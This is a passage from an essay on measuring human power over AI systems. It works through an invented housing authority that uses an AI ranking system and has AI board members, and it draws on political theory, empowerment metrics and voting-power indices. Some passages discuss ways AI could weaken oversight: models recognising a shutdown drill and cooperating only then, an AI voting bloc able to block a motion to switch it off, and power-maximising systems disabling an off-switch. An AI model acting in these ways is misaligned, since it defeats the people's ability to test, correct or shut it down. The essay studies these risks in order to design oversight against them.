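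The second half of Goldman's test separates power from luck. In "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980), Brian Barry defined power as a person's ability to change outcomes in the direction they want. Luck, in his sense, is the chance of getting what you want without trying. Suppose the commissioners get the allocations they want in 90% of cases, and would get them in 85% if they never intervened. Their luck is 85%, and intervening adds only 5 percentage points. If the supplier changed the system's priorities, the commissioners' luck might fall to 30%, and they would then learn how much they could change by intervening.

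Dowding extended the idea to "systematic luck", where some groups regularly get what they want because of their position in society, without having to act. Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund argue in *Power and Luck* that separating power from luck in this way exposes the limits of Dowding's rational-choice approach. Nagel's idea of treating preferences as the cause suggests a simpler check for the housing authority. The commissioners have influence if the supplier would retrain the system when their preferences changed, and have only been lucky if it wouldn't.

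### Domination without interference

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to care about power that nobody uses. On his view, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. The slave of a kind master may do as he pleases every day, but only because the master allows it.

The supplier could alter or withdraw the authority's AI systems at any time, so on Pettit's view it dominates the authority even if it has been helpful for three years. A contract that guaranteed a year's notice and a working copy of the model would reduce the domination, although nobody would notice a day-to-day difference.

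Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that this standard is impossible to meet, since a large enough group of people could always gang up on anyone. That seems right if any capacity to interfere counts. The view is more useful if domination comes in degrees, depending on how easily a party could interfere and what it would lose by doing so. A supplier that can change the rankings with one update then counts for much more than a hypothetical group that could gang up on someone.

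### Measuring what people could bring about

Computer scientists have tried to put numbers on capacity. Their oldest measure of this kind is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the most information that an agent's actions could carry to what it later observes:

E = max I(A; S)

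A is the action, S is the later observation, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, so it doesn't depend on what the agent usually does. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. A board that can pick from eight settings has 3 bits of empowerment if each setting produces a recognisably different list, 1 bit if they produce only two different lists, and none if the board can't detect any effect.

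A weakness of empowerment is that it counts trivial differences as much as important ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where a person might have any of four goals. One robot lets the person flip seven switches that have nothing to do with those goals, and another lets the person achieve whichever goal they have. Over three steps, the person has 9 bits of empowerment with the first robot and about 3.7 with the second.

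POWER, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2021), brings goals in. It asks how well an agent could do, starting from a given situation, on average over many possible goals. Leaving out a scaling factor and the value of the present moment, the formula is:

POWER(s) = average over goals R of V\*(s, R)

Here V\* is the best result the agent could achieve from situation s if its goal were R. Suppose we draw the value of each outcome at random between 0 and 1. An agent that can choose among three outcomes will get 0.75 on average, and one with only a single possible outcome will still get 0.5. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER therefore mixes control with luck, and that it depends on which goals we average over.

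Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, add up the chances of reaching each goal on a list:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it, given their actual knowledge and tendency to make mistakes. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who is certain to reach whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

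This is closer to what we want to know about the commissioners, but somebody has to write the list of goals, and splitting one goal into ten variants would make the board look more powerful. Heitzig and Potham also propose that AI systems maximise this measure, but people can score higher on it without an off switch than with one. By their own analysis, such a system would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, and it might disable the pause button too if it considered itself very empowering.

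Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest two statistics that an organisation could estimate from its logs: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how often the same events would have satisfied a goal picked at random from a list of possible goals. The second is close to what Barry calls luck. Suppose the board meets its monthly target 80% of the time. If 15 of the 20 targets it might have set would have been met anyway in a typical month, most of its success is luck, but if only four would have been, luck is a poor explanation. The organisation still can't tell from its logs whether the board could attain goals it never pursues, such as doing without the system.

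### An adviser that people can ignore

Caseworkers are free to ignore the ranking system, and Oberman's model is about how much that freedom is worth. It represents reliance as a number ε between 0 and 1, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. The first equation describes what happens next:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(xₜ) + εₜ D(xₜ, mₜ)

With probability 1 − ε, the situation x develops as it would if the person acted alone (T₀). With probability ε, it develops as the adviser's message m directs (D). The second equation describes how reliance changes:

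εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

Reliance fades at rate δ and grows at rate η, which is higher for flattering or engaging messages. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, reliance rises to 0.27 after one round and then approaches two-thirds.

Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W(x, ε) = max over the person's plans of (min over the adviser's messages of V)

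The person picks the best plan, assuming the adviser will then pick the worst messages. The main result is that W never rises as ε rises, whatever the person wants. For example, an adviser that people follow 80% of the time can do anything that one they follow 60% of the time can do. It can send the second adviser's messages three-quarters of the time and otherwise recommend what the person was going to do anyway. The worst it can do is therefore at least as bad.

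Oberman's simplest example is a numerical version of Pettit's kind master. The person earns 1 per round by doing a hard but valued task, and the guarantee is 1 − ε. If an adviser always recommends the valued task, actual earnings stay at 1, but the guarantee falls as the person relies more on the adviser, because they couldn't resist if the advice turned bad.

An adviser may also gain from building reliance if it benefits from approval and people who rely on it approve more readily, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one numerical example, the adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. A single check of influence at deployment therefore gives no useful limit on the eventual loss. An outside cap on ε does limit how much of the guarantee people can lose, but neither a cap nor regular resets of the adviser's memory would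 undo harm already done.

The result that power falls with reliance depends on two assumptions. The adviser must be able to recommend anything the person might do, which is realistic for a language model. The person's own plan must also not depend on what the messages say. This excludes a driver who is told to turn left, infers that there is traffic ahead, and finds a better route than the one suggested. Oberman leaves open whether power always falls with reliance for people who use advice in this way, as good caseworkers presumably do. The model also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skill through disuse. It represents reliance as one number, although a caseworker may trust the system on rent arrears but not on medical need. Oberman calls the second equation a deliberate caricature and doesn't test it on real users.

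To find out what caseworkers can guarantee, the authority has to see how they respond to bad advice. The earlier blind test, in which the system prevailed in 160 of 200 contested cases, would put ε at 0.8 and the guarantee at only 20%. The 20% may be too low, because caseworkers who follow decent advice 80% of the time might almost always reject terrible advice.

### Planting errors

Planted errors would supply that evidence. They are also useful for checking whether caseworkers who defer to the system are using their judgement. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, suggests the same test for anyone who oversees AI decisions. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

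At the housing authority, an outsider could slip 100 of these errors into the live queue over several months, follow each one all the way through, and remove it before it affects a real applicant. The results might look like this:

| What happened | Of 100 planted errors |
| --- | --- |
| A caseworker recorded a doubt | 60 |
| A caseworker overruled the recommendation | 45 |
| The applicant's place on the list changed | 30 |

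Caseworkers spotted 60 errors but corrected only 30. Better training might help with the 40 they missed. It would not help with the 15 they overruled without effect, perhaps because a manager reversed the correction or it came too late.

The errors have to be rare. If the authority filled the queue with them, caseworkers would be more alert than usual, and the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching simulated luggage missed about 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but about 30% when only one bag in 100 did.

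A reply to the post points out that such tests focus on expected, easily defined failures. They can also miss institutional reasons for inaction, such as fear of liability or a slow response to a correctly identified problem. Following the errors through to the list catches some of this. A deeper limit is that people can plant only errors they can recognise. If the system's worst mistakes are too subtle for anyone at the authority to devise, the test will overestimate the catch rate.

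### Switching the system off

A shutdown drill tests the board's unused right directly. Beforehand, the commissioners say in a private ballot whether they would switch the system off if doing so cost nothing. The authority then turns it off for two weeks and records whether the switch works and how the office copes. Together, the ballot and the drill can distinguish the three explanations for the board's inaction:

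| Explanation | Private ballot | Drill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contentment | Keep the system | The office copes |
| Fear of the cost | Switch it off | The office copes, perhaps with a backlog |
| Lost ability | Either | The switch fails, or nobody can do the work |

The ballot can't settle the last row, because people can be both content and powerless. John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he longs to see. He wakes and stays gladly, without knowing that he couldn't leave.

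If the problem is the burden of a shutdown, the drill helps to measure it. Suppose staff can rank 250 applications a week by hand and 400 arrive, so the backlog grows by 150 a week. The commissioners may find this less serious than they had imagined, or may see that they would need more staff before they could use their right to shut the system down. The drill should also include the vote, because if all three AI members opposed a shutdown, it would pass only if all four human commissioners supported it.

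Drills can make people look more capable than they are. Staff who know the date will prepare, and two weeks without the system are easier to manage than a year. The supplier may cooperate with a drill but go to court over a cancellation. The AI systems may also recognise a drill, just as they may recognise a rerun. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance. A model that recognised a drill might hand over its work in perfect order during the drill, but not when the board meant to replace it.

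The authority can reduce these problems by choosing the date at random and having an independent engineer cut the system's access, so that the shutdown doesn't depend on the system's cooperation. It can also require the board to vote at the end of each drill on whether to switch the system back on, so that neither the supplier nor the model can predict for certain that the shutdown will be temporary.

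## Do resources show who has power?

A shutdown drill disrupts the hypothetical housing authority for two weeks, while counting its caseworkers, money and computing power takes an afternoon. Most published figures on power count resources like these. Dahl called the resources an actor could draw on its base, and described the base as "inert, passive" because it affects nobody until somebody uses it. Counting it therefore only supports a guess about how others will respond.

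Kenny, who criticised equating a power with its use, also distinguished a power from its vehicle, the ingredient or structure that gives a thing the power. Whisky has the power to intoxicate people, and the vehicle of that power is the alcohol it contains. Morriss used the term "vehicle fallacy" for the mistake of treating the two as the same. A researcher commits this fallacy by listing a city's richest residents and calling them its most powerful.

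### Strong hands and unknown games

The United States had more of nearly every military resource than North Vietnam, but it lost the war. In a 1979 article, Baldwin called such cases the paradox of unrealised power. The usual explanation is that the side with more resources had the power but lacked the will or skill to convert it into results. But one can say this whenever that side loses, so the explanation can be used to defend any count of resources as a measure of power, whatever the evidence.

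Baldwin thought that an actor with large resources may never have had the power they seemed to give it. A resource is useful only for a given scope, just as the strength of a hand of cards depends on the game. One of his examples is a plane loaded with nuclear bombs, which may be worse than useless when the situation calls for conventional bombs and there is no time to reload.

The caseworkers' right to overrule the ranking system is similar. It is very useful for getting one family a flat but nearly useless for changing the criteria used to rank everyone else. Forty caseworkers with that right have no more say over the criteria than one does.

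Baldwin's argument also has a weakness, because anyone can explain a defeat afterwards by saying that the loser had the wrong resources for that scope. To avoid this, researchers have to name the scope and the relevant resources beforehand and then see who prevails. International relations scholars have done most of this testing, because they have two centuries of data on resources and disputes.

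### Six shares and an average

The standard count of national resources is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which David Singer and colleagues developed for the Correlates of War project and published in 1972. It has six components:

- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military spending
- military personnel

For each component, the index takes a state's share of the world total. The score is the plain average of the six shares:

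CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

China scored 0.199 for 2007 and the United States scored 0.142. The United States accounted for a little under half of the world's military spending, but China had a fifth of the world's people and made over a third of its steel. Each component counts for a sixth of the score, so a rise of six percentage points in a country's share of steel adds 0.01, as does the same rise in its share of military spending. China's share of steel has since passed one half, which has raised its score, although much of that steel was used to build blocks of flats.

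Nobody derived the equal weights from evidence about who gets their way, and other indices use different weights. In an index by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a forecast of national output multiplied by output per head carries 0.83% of the total weight (*Economic capability 2035*, 2026).

That product comes from *The Power of Nations* (2018), in which the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that gross figures such as population and GDP mislead because they include a country's assets but not its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but feeding, schooling, policing and defending it, and caring for people in old age, use up some of that output. A government can use only the remainder against other states. China lost the first Opium War, which began in 1839, even though its economy was still far larger than Britain's.

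Subtracting these costs directly would be better, but no reliable figures for them go back two centuries. Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per head, using GDP per head as a proxy for how efficiently a country uses its resources. The product equals GDP² divided by population, so if two countries have the same GDP and one has twice as many people, the more populous one scores half as much.

Another net measure does subtract. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online course text, describes the "surplus domestic product" that Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, which is GDP minus the least a country must spend to keep its population alive. The choice between these measures matters a great deal. The following comparison uses rough GDP figures for 2007, adjusted for local prices, and puts subsistence at $3 per person per day:

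| Measure | United States | China | US figure divided by China's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CINC | 0.142 | 0.199 | 0.7 |
| GDP | $14.5 trillion | $9 trillion | 1.6 |
| Surplus domestic product | $14.2 trillion | $7.6 trillion | 1.9 |
| GDP times GDP per head (in millions of billions) | 700 | 61 | 11 |

Every row compares the same two countries, yet the United States ranges from somewhat behind to eleven times ahead. Deciding which row is right requires checking the measures against outcomes, because counting steel or soldiers more carefully would not settle it.

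### Do the counts predict who wins?

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested how well the capability ratio, the form of CINC that most researchers use, predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes. In these disputes, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The ratio is one state's score divided by the sum of both states' scores, so for China against the United States in 2007 it is 0.199 / (0.199 + 0.142), or 0.58. The ratio predicted dispute outcomes barely better than random guessing.

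They then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, by training a machine learning model on past disputes. The model uses the same underlying data on the two states to estimate how likely each side is to win and how likely a stalemate is. The DOE score predicted outcomes better than the original measure by an order of magnitude.

Since both measures use the same data, the components must have contained useful information that was lost in averaging. Averaging assumes, for example, that an extra percentage point of the world's soldiers is worth the same to a state with modern industry as to one without. A single number showing which side is bigger is also a poor guide to whether either side will win, and most militarised disputes end in stalemate.

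A bad measure can also lead to wrong conclusions about other questions. When Carroll and Kenkel used the DOE score to repeat a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state with the least benefits has a preponderance of power, contrary to the original conclusions. They also used the new score in 18 other analyses of pairs of states, where it usually improved the fit both to the data used to estimate the models and to data held back from them.

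Beckley similarly compared gross and net indicators. The net measure better predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. It also improved the fit of most of the recent studies from leading journals that he re-estimated. However, he checked the fit only on the data used for estimation, and a measure that fits those data well can still fail on new cases.

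Despite these results, resources could decide most disagreements between states and still predict poorly among the few that become disputes. Those few are unrepresentative, because a weak state that expects to lose will often give way before a dispute starts. The weak states that do stand up to a stronger one tend to have some reason for confidence, such as difficult terrain or caring more about the issue than their opponent does. Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions describes this kind of early giving way, which also kept cases out of the override logs.

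### How much is under human control?

Some measures people might use to track human influence resemble CINC, such as the share of computing power, capital, income or working time that remains under human control. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as "control".

Measured by legal ownership, the human share of resources is 100% and may well stay there. AI systems generally can't hold property, so every chip and share certificate belongs to a person, a company or a public body. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing performance had risen from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, with governments and universities among the other owners. Although this is a large shift between kinds of owner, a data series based on legal title would have recorded no loss to AI systems. It would still record none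 if the owners stopped understanding what their machines did.

Usage figures are more informative. Anthropic's September 2026 report on its own research describes how the company allocates its computing power, which shows what the machines are working on. To learn whether people control the allocation, one would also need to know who set it and whether the work would change if those people changed their minds.

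Capital and income have the same problem in a different form. Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion of tracking what AI systems spend without supervision gets closer to control than wealth does, since a family trust can be worth a fortune while software makes all its investments. Income gives people influence as customers, and very little over the rules of a housing authority that has no competitors. An income series could even rise during what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. (Labour's share of income matters for another reason, the leverage workers have because others need them.)

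Working time is the most useful of the four because it limits how many files people can read carefully. Suppose caseworkers at the invented authority spend 100 hours a week reading files. With 400 applications, that is 15 minutes each. If the hours fall to 20, they have three minutes each. If a careful reading takes half an hour, they can then give one to at most 40 files and can't have read the other 90% carefully, whatever the override log records. But caseworkers with plenty of time may still approve whatever the system recommends.

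### Two authorities with the same budget

Suppose a neighbouring city also has a housing authority, with the same number of staff and applications. Each authority spends $2 million a year on computing and runs a ranking system of the same size. In the same month, both boards vote to give priority to families with a baby.

At the first authority, staff change the criteria and the system follows them. At the second, the supplier fixed the priorities in training. Staff add the board's decision to the system's instructions, where it has almost no effect. To measure the difference, each authority takes one week's 400 applications, 60 of them from families with a baby, and runs them through its system with and without the board's decision:

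| | First authority | Second authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly spending on computing | $2 million | $2 million |
| Caseworker hours per week | 100 | 100 |
| Families with a baby in the top 50, without the decision | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Families with a baby in the top 50, with the decision | 42 of 60 (70%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| The board's M over these families' places | 0.50 | 0.02 |

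The top two rows are the same for each authority, so no total of those rows alone could tell the authorities apart. Dahl suggested this type of comparison for another purpose. Once we know the responses, we can compare how efficiently different actors use the same base.

If the second authority doubled its computing budget, its system might write longer reasons for every ranking. A chart of public computing power would show a gain, but the board's M would still be 0.02. The caseworkers might also find the longer reasons harder to resist.

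Beckley's idea of net resources helps here. Each authority could subtract the computing power it cannot redirect, which would leave the first with $2 million and the second with roughly nothing. But they can only do this after a test like the one in the table, so the net figure is no longer easy to obtain.

"Unable" may also be too strong. In two 1962 articles, the economist John Harsanyi treated costs as a dimension of power: what it costs one party to influence another, and what it would cost the other to refuse. The articles reached Dahl too late to use in *Who Governs?*, but Baldwin notes that Dahl thought the point important enough to draw attention to them in an appendix. Suppose the second authority's supplier would retrain the system for $1.5 million, while the first authority can change its criteria for $5,000 in staff time. Both boards can then redirect their systems, but the second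 would have to spend three-quarters of a year's computing budget each time. The record should therefore include the price of a redirection next to M.

### Counting as an early warning

Resource figures are still worth keeping because they cost little to collect and often change before other measures do. An authority may cut its caseworkers' hours in January, run its next blind test in December, and find only two years later that nobody can rank applications by hand. The payroll shows the cut within a month. Payroll records, unlike the blind tests, also cover the period before the system was introduced. Long coverage is also much of the appeal of CINC, which covers every year since 1816.

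The DOE score suggests a better way to use such figures. Suppose 100 housing authorities report caseworker hours per application, the price of changing the ranking criteria, and the share of computing power they can reassign. Thirty of them also run the blind test and measure how often people win contested cases. Researchers could use 20 of those 30 to fit a model that predicts this rate from the resource figures, then check its predictions on the other 10. If it predicted well, they could use it to estimate people's influence at the 70 authorities that never ran the test. They should also keep the separate resource figures, since a simple average might hide what matters here, as it did with states.

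How much we can trust such estimates depends on what we use them for. Knox, Lucas and Cho (2022) studied learned proxies, which are measures that a model infers from other data, and concluded that in many common research settings they allow valid tests of whether an effect exists and in which direction it runs. This is a weaker claim than saying that they measure the effect's size accurately. The direction may be enough to decide which of the 70 authorities to inspect.

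The relation between resources and influence will also change. Steel was a reasonable sign of a state's strength in 1900 and is a much worse one now. With AI systems, a comparable change might take two years. A caseworker with 15 minutes per file may be able to check a system that gives a score and a sentence of explanation, but not its successor, which produces 20 pages. Researchers therefore have to continue the blind tests at some authorities every year and use the results to refit the model. They should choose those authorities at random, because those that volunteer probably have less to hide.

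Managers may respond to the measure too. If a government required 15 minutes of human attention for every application, some offices would leave each file open on a screen for 15 minutes. Recorded hours would rise, and so would the model's estimate of human influence, until the next blind test showed that the caseworkers prevailed no more often than before.

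## How much voting power do people keep on a board with AI members?

Votes are a resource too, but a measurable one, because the rules fix what each vote can do. Calculating what four votes out of seven could achieve takes arithmetic and an assumption about how the other members vote, but no record of past disputes. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption, and AI members make it harder to defend because copies of one model may all vote the same way.

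### Votes and swings

In weighted voting, each voter has a number of votes, and a proposal passes if the votes for it reach a quota. From 1958 to 1972, France, West Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. Luxembourg therefore had no voting power, even though it held 6% of the votes.

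A winning coalition is a set of voters whose yes votes are enough to pass a decision. It is minimal if the loss of any member would leave it without enough votes. France, West Germany and Italy formed a minimal winning coalition with exactly the 12 votes needed. A swing is a situation in which one voter can change the outcome by switching their vote. Voting indices count swings, and they differ in the probability they assign to each situation.

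Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed the first such measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. They imagined that every voter tosses a fair coin, so that all combinations of yes and no are equally likely. With n voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. If voter i has a swing in ηᵢ of them, then:

Chance of a swing = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Banzhaf index = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

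The first line gives the probability that voter i decides the outcome. The second turns the same counts into shares that add up to 100%.

The Shapley–Shubik index (1954) imagines instead that the voters join a coalition one by one, in random order. The voter whose arrival brings it up to the quota is the pivot. There are n! possible orders, and if voter i is the pivot in m(i) of them:

Shapley–Shubik index = m(i) / n!

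Riker suggests that people want to be the last member to join a coalition because that member can presumably control how the coalition divides its winnings. A second probability model gives the same numbers. Each proposal's appeal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and every voter votes yes with that probability. Lopsided votes are more common in this model than when each voter flips a coin.

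The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that members of a committee usually want it to do something, or to stop it from doing something, and aren't dividing a prize. He split the swings in two. If W of the 2ⁿ possible coalitions are winning ones:

Power to prevent action = ηᵢ / W

Power to initiate action = ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − W)

Voter i's power to prevent is the share of winning coalitions that would fail if voter i left. Voter i's power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that would win if voter i joined. A member with a veto has a power to prevent of 100% but may have very little power to initiate.

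### Three AI votes or one bloc of three

The invented housing authority's board has four human commissioners and three AI members, and a motion needs four votes to pass. If all seven vote independently, each member casts the deciding vote when the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of 64 cases (31%). Every member has equal power, so the four people together hold four-sevenths of the total, or 57%, on both indices.

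Now suppose that the three AI seats always vote alike. The board then has five independent voters, one of them with three votes. The four people can vote in 16 ways:

| People voting yes | Number of ways | If the AI seats vote yes | If the AI seats vote no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | 4 | Passes | Fails |
| 2 | 6 | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | 4 | Passes | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | Passes | Passes |

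The bloc decides the outcome in the 14 cases where the four people disagree among themselves. Each person decides it in only 2 of 16 cases, when the bloc votes one way and the other three people all vote the other way. That gives 14 + (4 × 2) = 22 deciding votes, or swings. The people have 8 of them, so their combined share on the Banzhaf index is 36%.

People hold 40% of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index. The AI bloc is equally likely to arrive in any of five positions and is the pivot in all but the first and last, so it holds the other 60%. The Banzhaf index gives a different result because it treats each vote as a coin toss. Coin tosses usually divide the people, and the bloc has the most power when they are divided.

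A voter's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half the chance of a swing. A person is on the winning side 56% of the time, down from 66% when the AI seats voted independently, while the bloc is on it 94% of the time. In Barry's terms, most of the 56% is luck, since a commissioner who stayed at home would still get their preferred result half the time.

The four people can pass or block anything when they all agree, so the bloc has power only when they disagree. Disagreement is normal on a board and is much of the reason for having one.

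Voting power also depends on attendance, since commissioners can fall ill and AI members can't. If one commissioner is away, the remaining three can't pass anything without an AI vote. If the rules required only a majority of those present, three votes out of five would be enough when two commissioners were away, and the AI bloc could pass any measure on its own.

### RAND's coalition model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) also starts from coalitions. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision. A coalition is decisive for a choice if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everybody else wants. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They intend these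 three metrics to work for many kinds of decision, so that people could compare a ministry with a company and notice if human agency starts eroding faster.

The three routes to erosion that Boudreaux described in his interview affect coalitions differently. Automating people out of a decision removes them from the coalitions. Giving AI systems a vote creates new coalitions with AI members. Agenda control can leave every coalition as it was while changing the options they decide on, so it would not show up in a list of board members and voting rules.

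In the model, the process ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state once AI systems were in control. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

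The housing board shows what the coalition metrics add to the indices, and where the two disagree. In every row below except the first, the AI seats vote as a bloc:

| Board | Minimal winning coalitions | People in each | One person's chance of a swing | People's share (Banzhaf) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four votes pass, AI seats independent | 35 | 1 to 4 | 31% | 57% |
| Four votes pass | 5 | 1 or 4 | 13% | 36% |
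| Five votes pass | 6 | 2 | 19% | 52% |
| Four votes pass, at least two from people | 7 | 2 or 4 | 25% | 62% |
| All seven must agree | 1 | 4 | 6% | 80% |
| A fourth AI seat replaces a person, four votes pass | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The seats and the voting rules are the same in the first two rows. In both, the smallest winning coalition has four seats, and every minimal winning coalition includes a person. An auditor who listed the minimal winning coalitions from the written rules would count 35 both times and report no change, although each person's chance of deciding a vote falls by more than half from the first row to the second. The count drops to five only if the auditor already knows that the AI seats vote together.

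Raising the quota to five produces the opposite error. People's Banzhaf share rises from 36% to 52%, which looks like a recovery. But the four people can no longer pass anything by themselves, since every winning coalition now includes the AI seats. Coleman's measures pick this up. The bloc's power to initiate falls from 88% to 52%, while its power to prevent rises from 88% to 100%. One of the motions it could prevent is a motion to switch the AI systems off. (The Shapley–Shubik index gives people 40% under both quotas and so registers no change.)

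Under a unanimity rule, the board literally fits the description of the end state, because only one minimal coalition exists and it decides everything. Yet that coalition includes all four people, and each of them has a veto, so a researcher should check who is in the last remaining coalition before raising the alarm. The people's 80% share isn't reassuring either, because each person decides the outcome in only one case out of 16 and the board will hardly ever pass anything. I would therefore record each person's chance of deciding the outcome alongside the shares.

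In the last row, humans lose all their voting power after one appointment. A yearly chart of seats would understate this loss, showing only a fall in the human share from 57% to 43%. The loss might still be reversible, because whoever appoints the commissioners could take the fourth seat back. Reversing it becomes hard if AI systems also control the appointing body, which is a good reason to track many institutions together, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend.

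They also recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. Requiring one person would change nothing on this board, because the bloc already needs one ally. Requiring two would double each person's chance of a swing, from 13% to 25%, and still let the four people act alone. If I had to choose a rule from this table for the authority, I would choose the two-person minimum.

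### Do the indices measure power or only rules?

Members of a real board don't vote at random, and Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made this their main criticism of voting power indices in the 1990s, when many researchers were calculating them for the Council of the European Union. They objected that the indices ignore what governments want. Treating all coalitions as equally likely gives misleading results because governments with similar views vote together far more often than those at opposite ends of a dispute. The indices also left out the power of the Commission and the European Parliament over what the Council voted on.

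Members' preferences can affect who decides the outcome on the invented board. Suppose the board has to cap rents at some share of tenants' income and chooses the figure that the median member wants. The four people want 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. If all three AI members want 28%, the median of the seven is 28%, and the AI bloc gets what it wants. If they want 40%, the median is 35%, and if they want 10%, it is 20%. In both of these cases, the median member is a person.

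By Nagel's test, which is whether an actor's preferences affect the outcome, the bloc has considerable influence even when its views are not moderate and it never gets its own figure. Changing what the bloc wants from 10% to 40% moves the cap from 20% to 35%.

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the coin-toss model against election results. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the winner would get less than 50.1% of the vote in about 95 elections out of 100. Real elections are hardly ever that close. The model also implies that a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks with the square root of the electorate, which Banzhaf had used to argue that the American Electoral College favours voters in large states. Gelman and colleagues found that the closeness of American and European elections depends much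 less on the size of the electorate than the model predicts. A voter's chance of being decisive is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, and most of the supposed advantage of large states disappears.

Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who wrote the standard book on the subject in 1998, replied to critics like Garrett and Tsebelis that the indices measure the power a member gets from the rules alone. Anyone designing a voting rule has to ignore current preferences, because the rule will outlast them. On this view, the coin toss represents ignorance about future votes rather than a forecast of them. Finding out who has power on a particular board this year also requires knowing its members' actual preferences.

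I think this reply is right, especially for AI members. A supplier can replace a model overnight, and its successor may vote quite differently. An authority that relied on the present model's moderate positions on rent would be like Pettit's slave with the kind master. It can use the index to see what the seats could do if those positions changed.

The reply is harder to apply to the bloc. How the three seats vote is a matter of behaviour, so a pure measure of the rules should leave out their similarity and give 57%. But one model fills all three seats because of a contract, which will also outlast this year's motions. It seems more sensible to treat the contract as part of the rules and then find out how alike the seats vote.

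### How alike do the copies vote?

The authority can measure this directly, because it can ask the same AI seat to vote on the same motion repeatedly. Suppose it takes 200 past motions and runs each seat separately on the board papers, 20 times per motion. Suppose also that the model votes yes in 90% of runs on half of the motions, and in 10% of runs on the other half. Two seats then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and all three agree 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of the time.

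The correlation between two seats follows from the same data. If p is the probability of a yes on a given motion, and p̄ is its average over all motions:

ρ = variance of p / (p̄ × (1 − p̄))

Here the ratio is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. It would be 0 if the model were equally undecided on every motion, and 1 if the model always gave the same answer to the same papers.

To see what this means for the people, let u be the share of motions on which all three AI seats vote alike. When they do, a commissioner has a swing only if the other three people all oppose them, which coin tosses produce one time in eight. When the AI seats split, the chance is three in eight. So:

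One person's chance of a swing = u/8 + 3(1 − u)/8

| AI seats unanimous | One person's chance of a swing |
| --- | --- |
| 25% of motions (independent coin tosses) | 31% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 73% | 19% |
| 100% (a perfect bloc) | 13% |

Easy motions inflate the estimate of how much the AI seats act as a bloc, because members who decide independently would still all vote to repair a leaking roof. The authority should therefore also have the commissioners vote on the motions in a private ballot, and look separately at the motions that split the commissioners. If the AI seats are unanimous on 73% of all motions but on only 50% of the disputed ones, 50% is the better figure to use.

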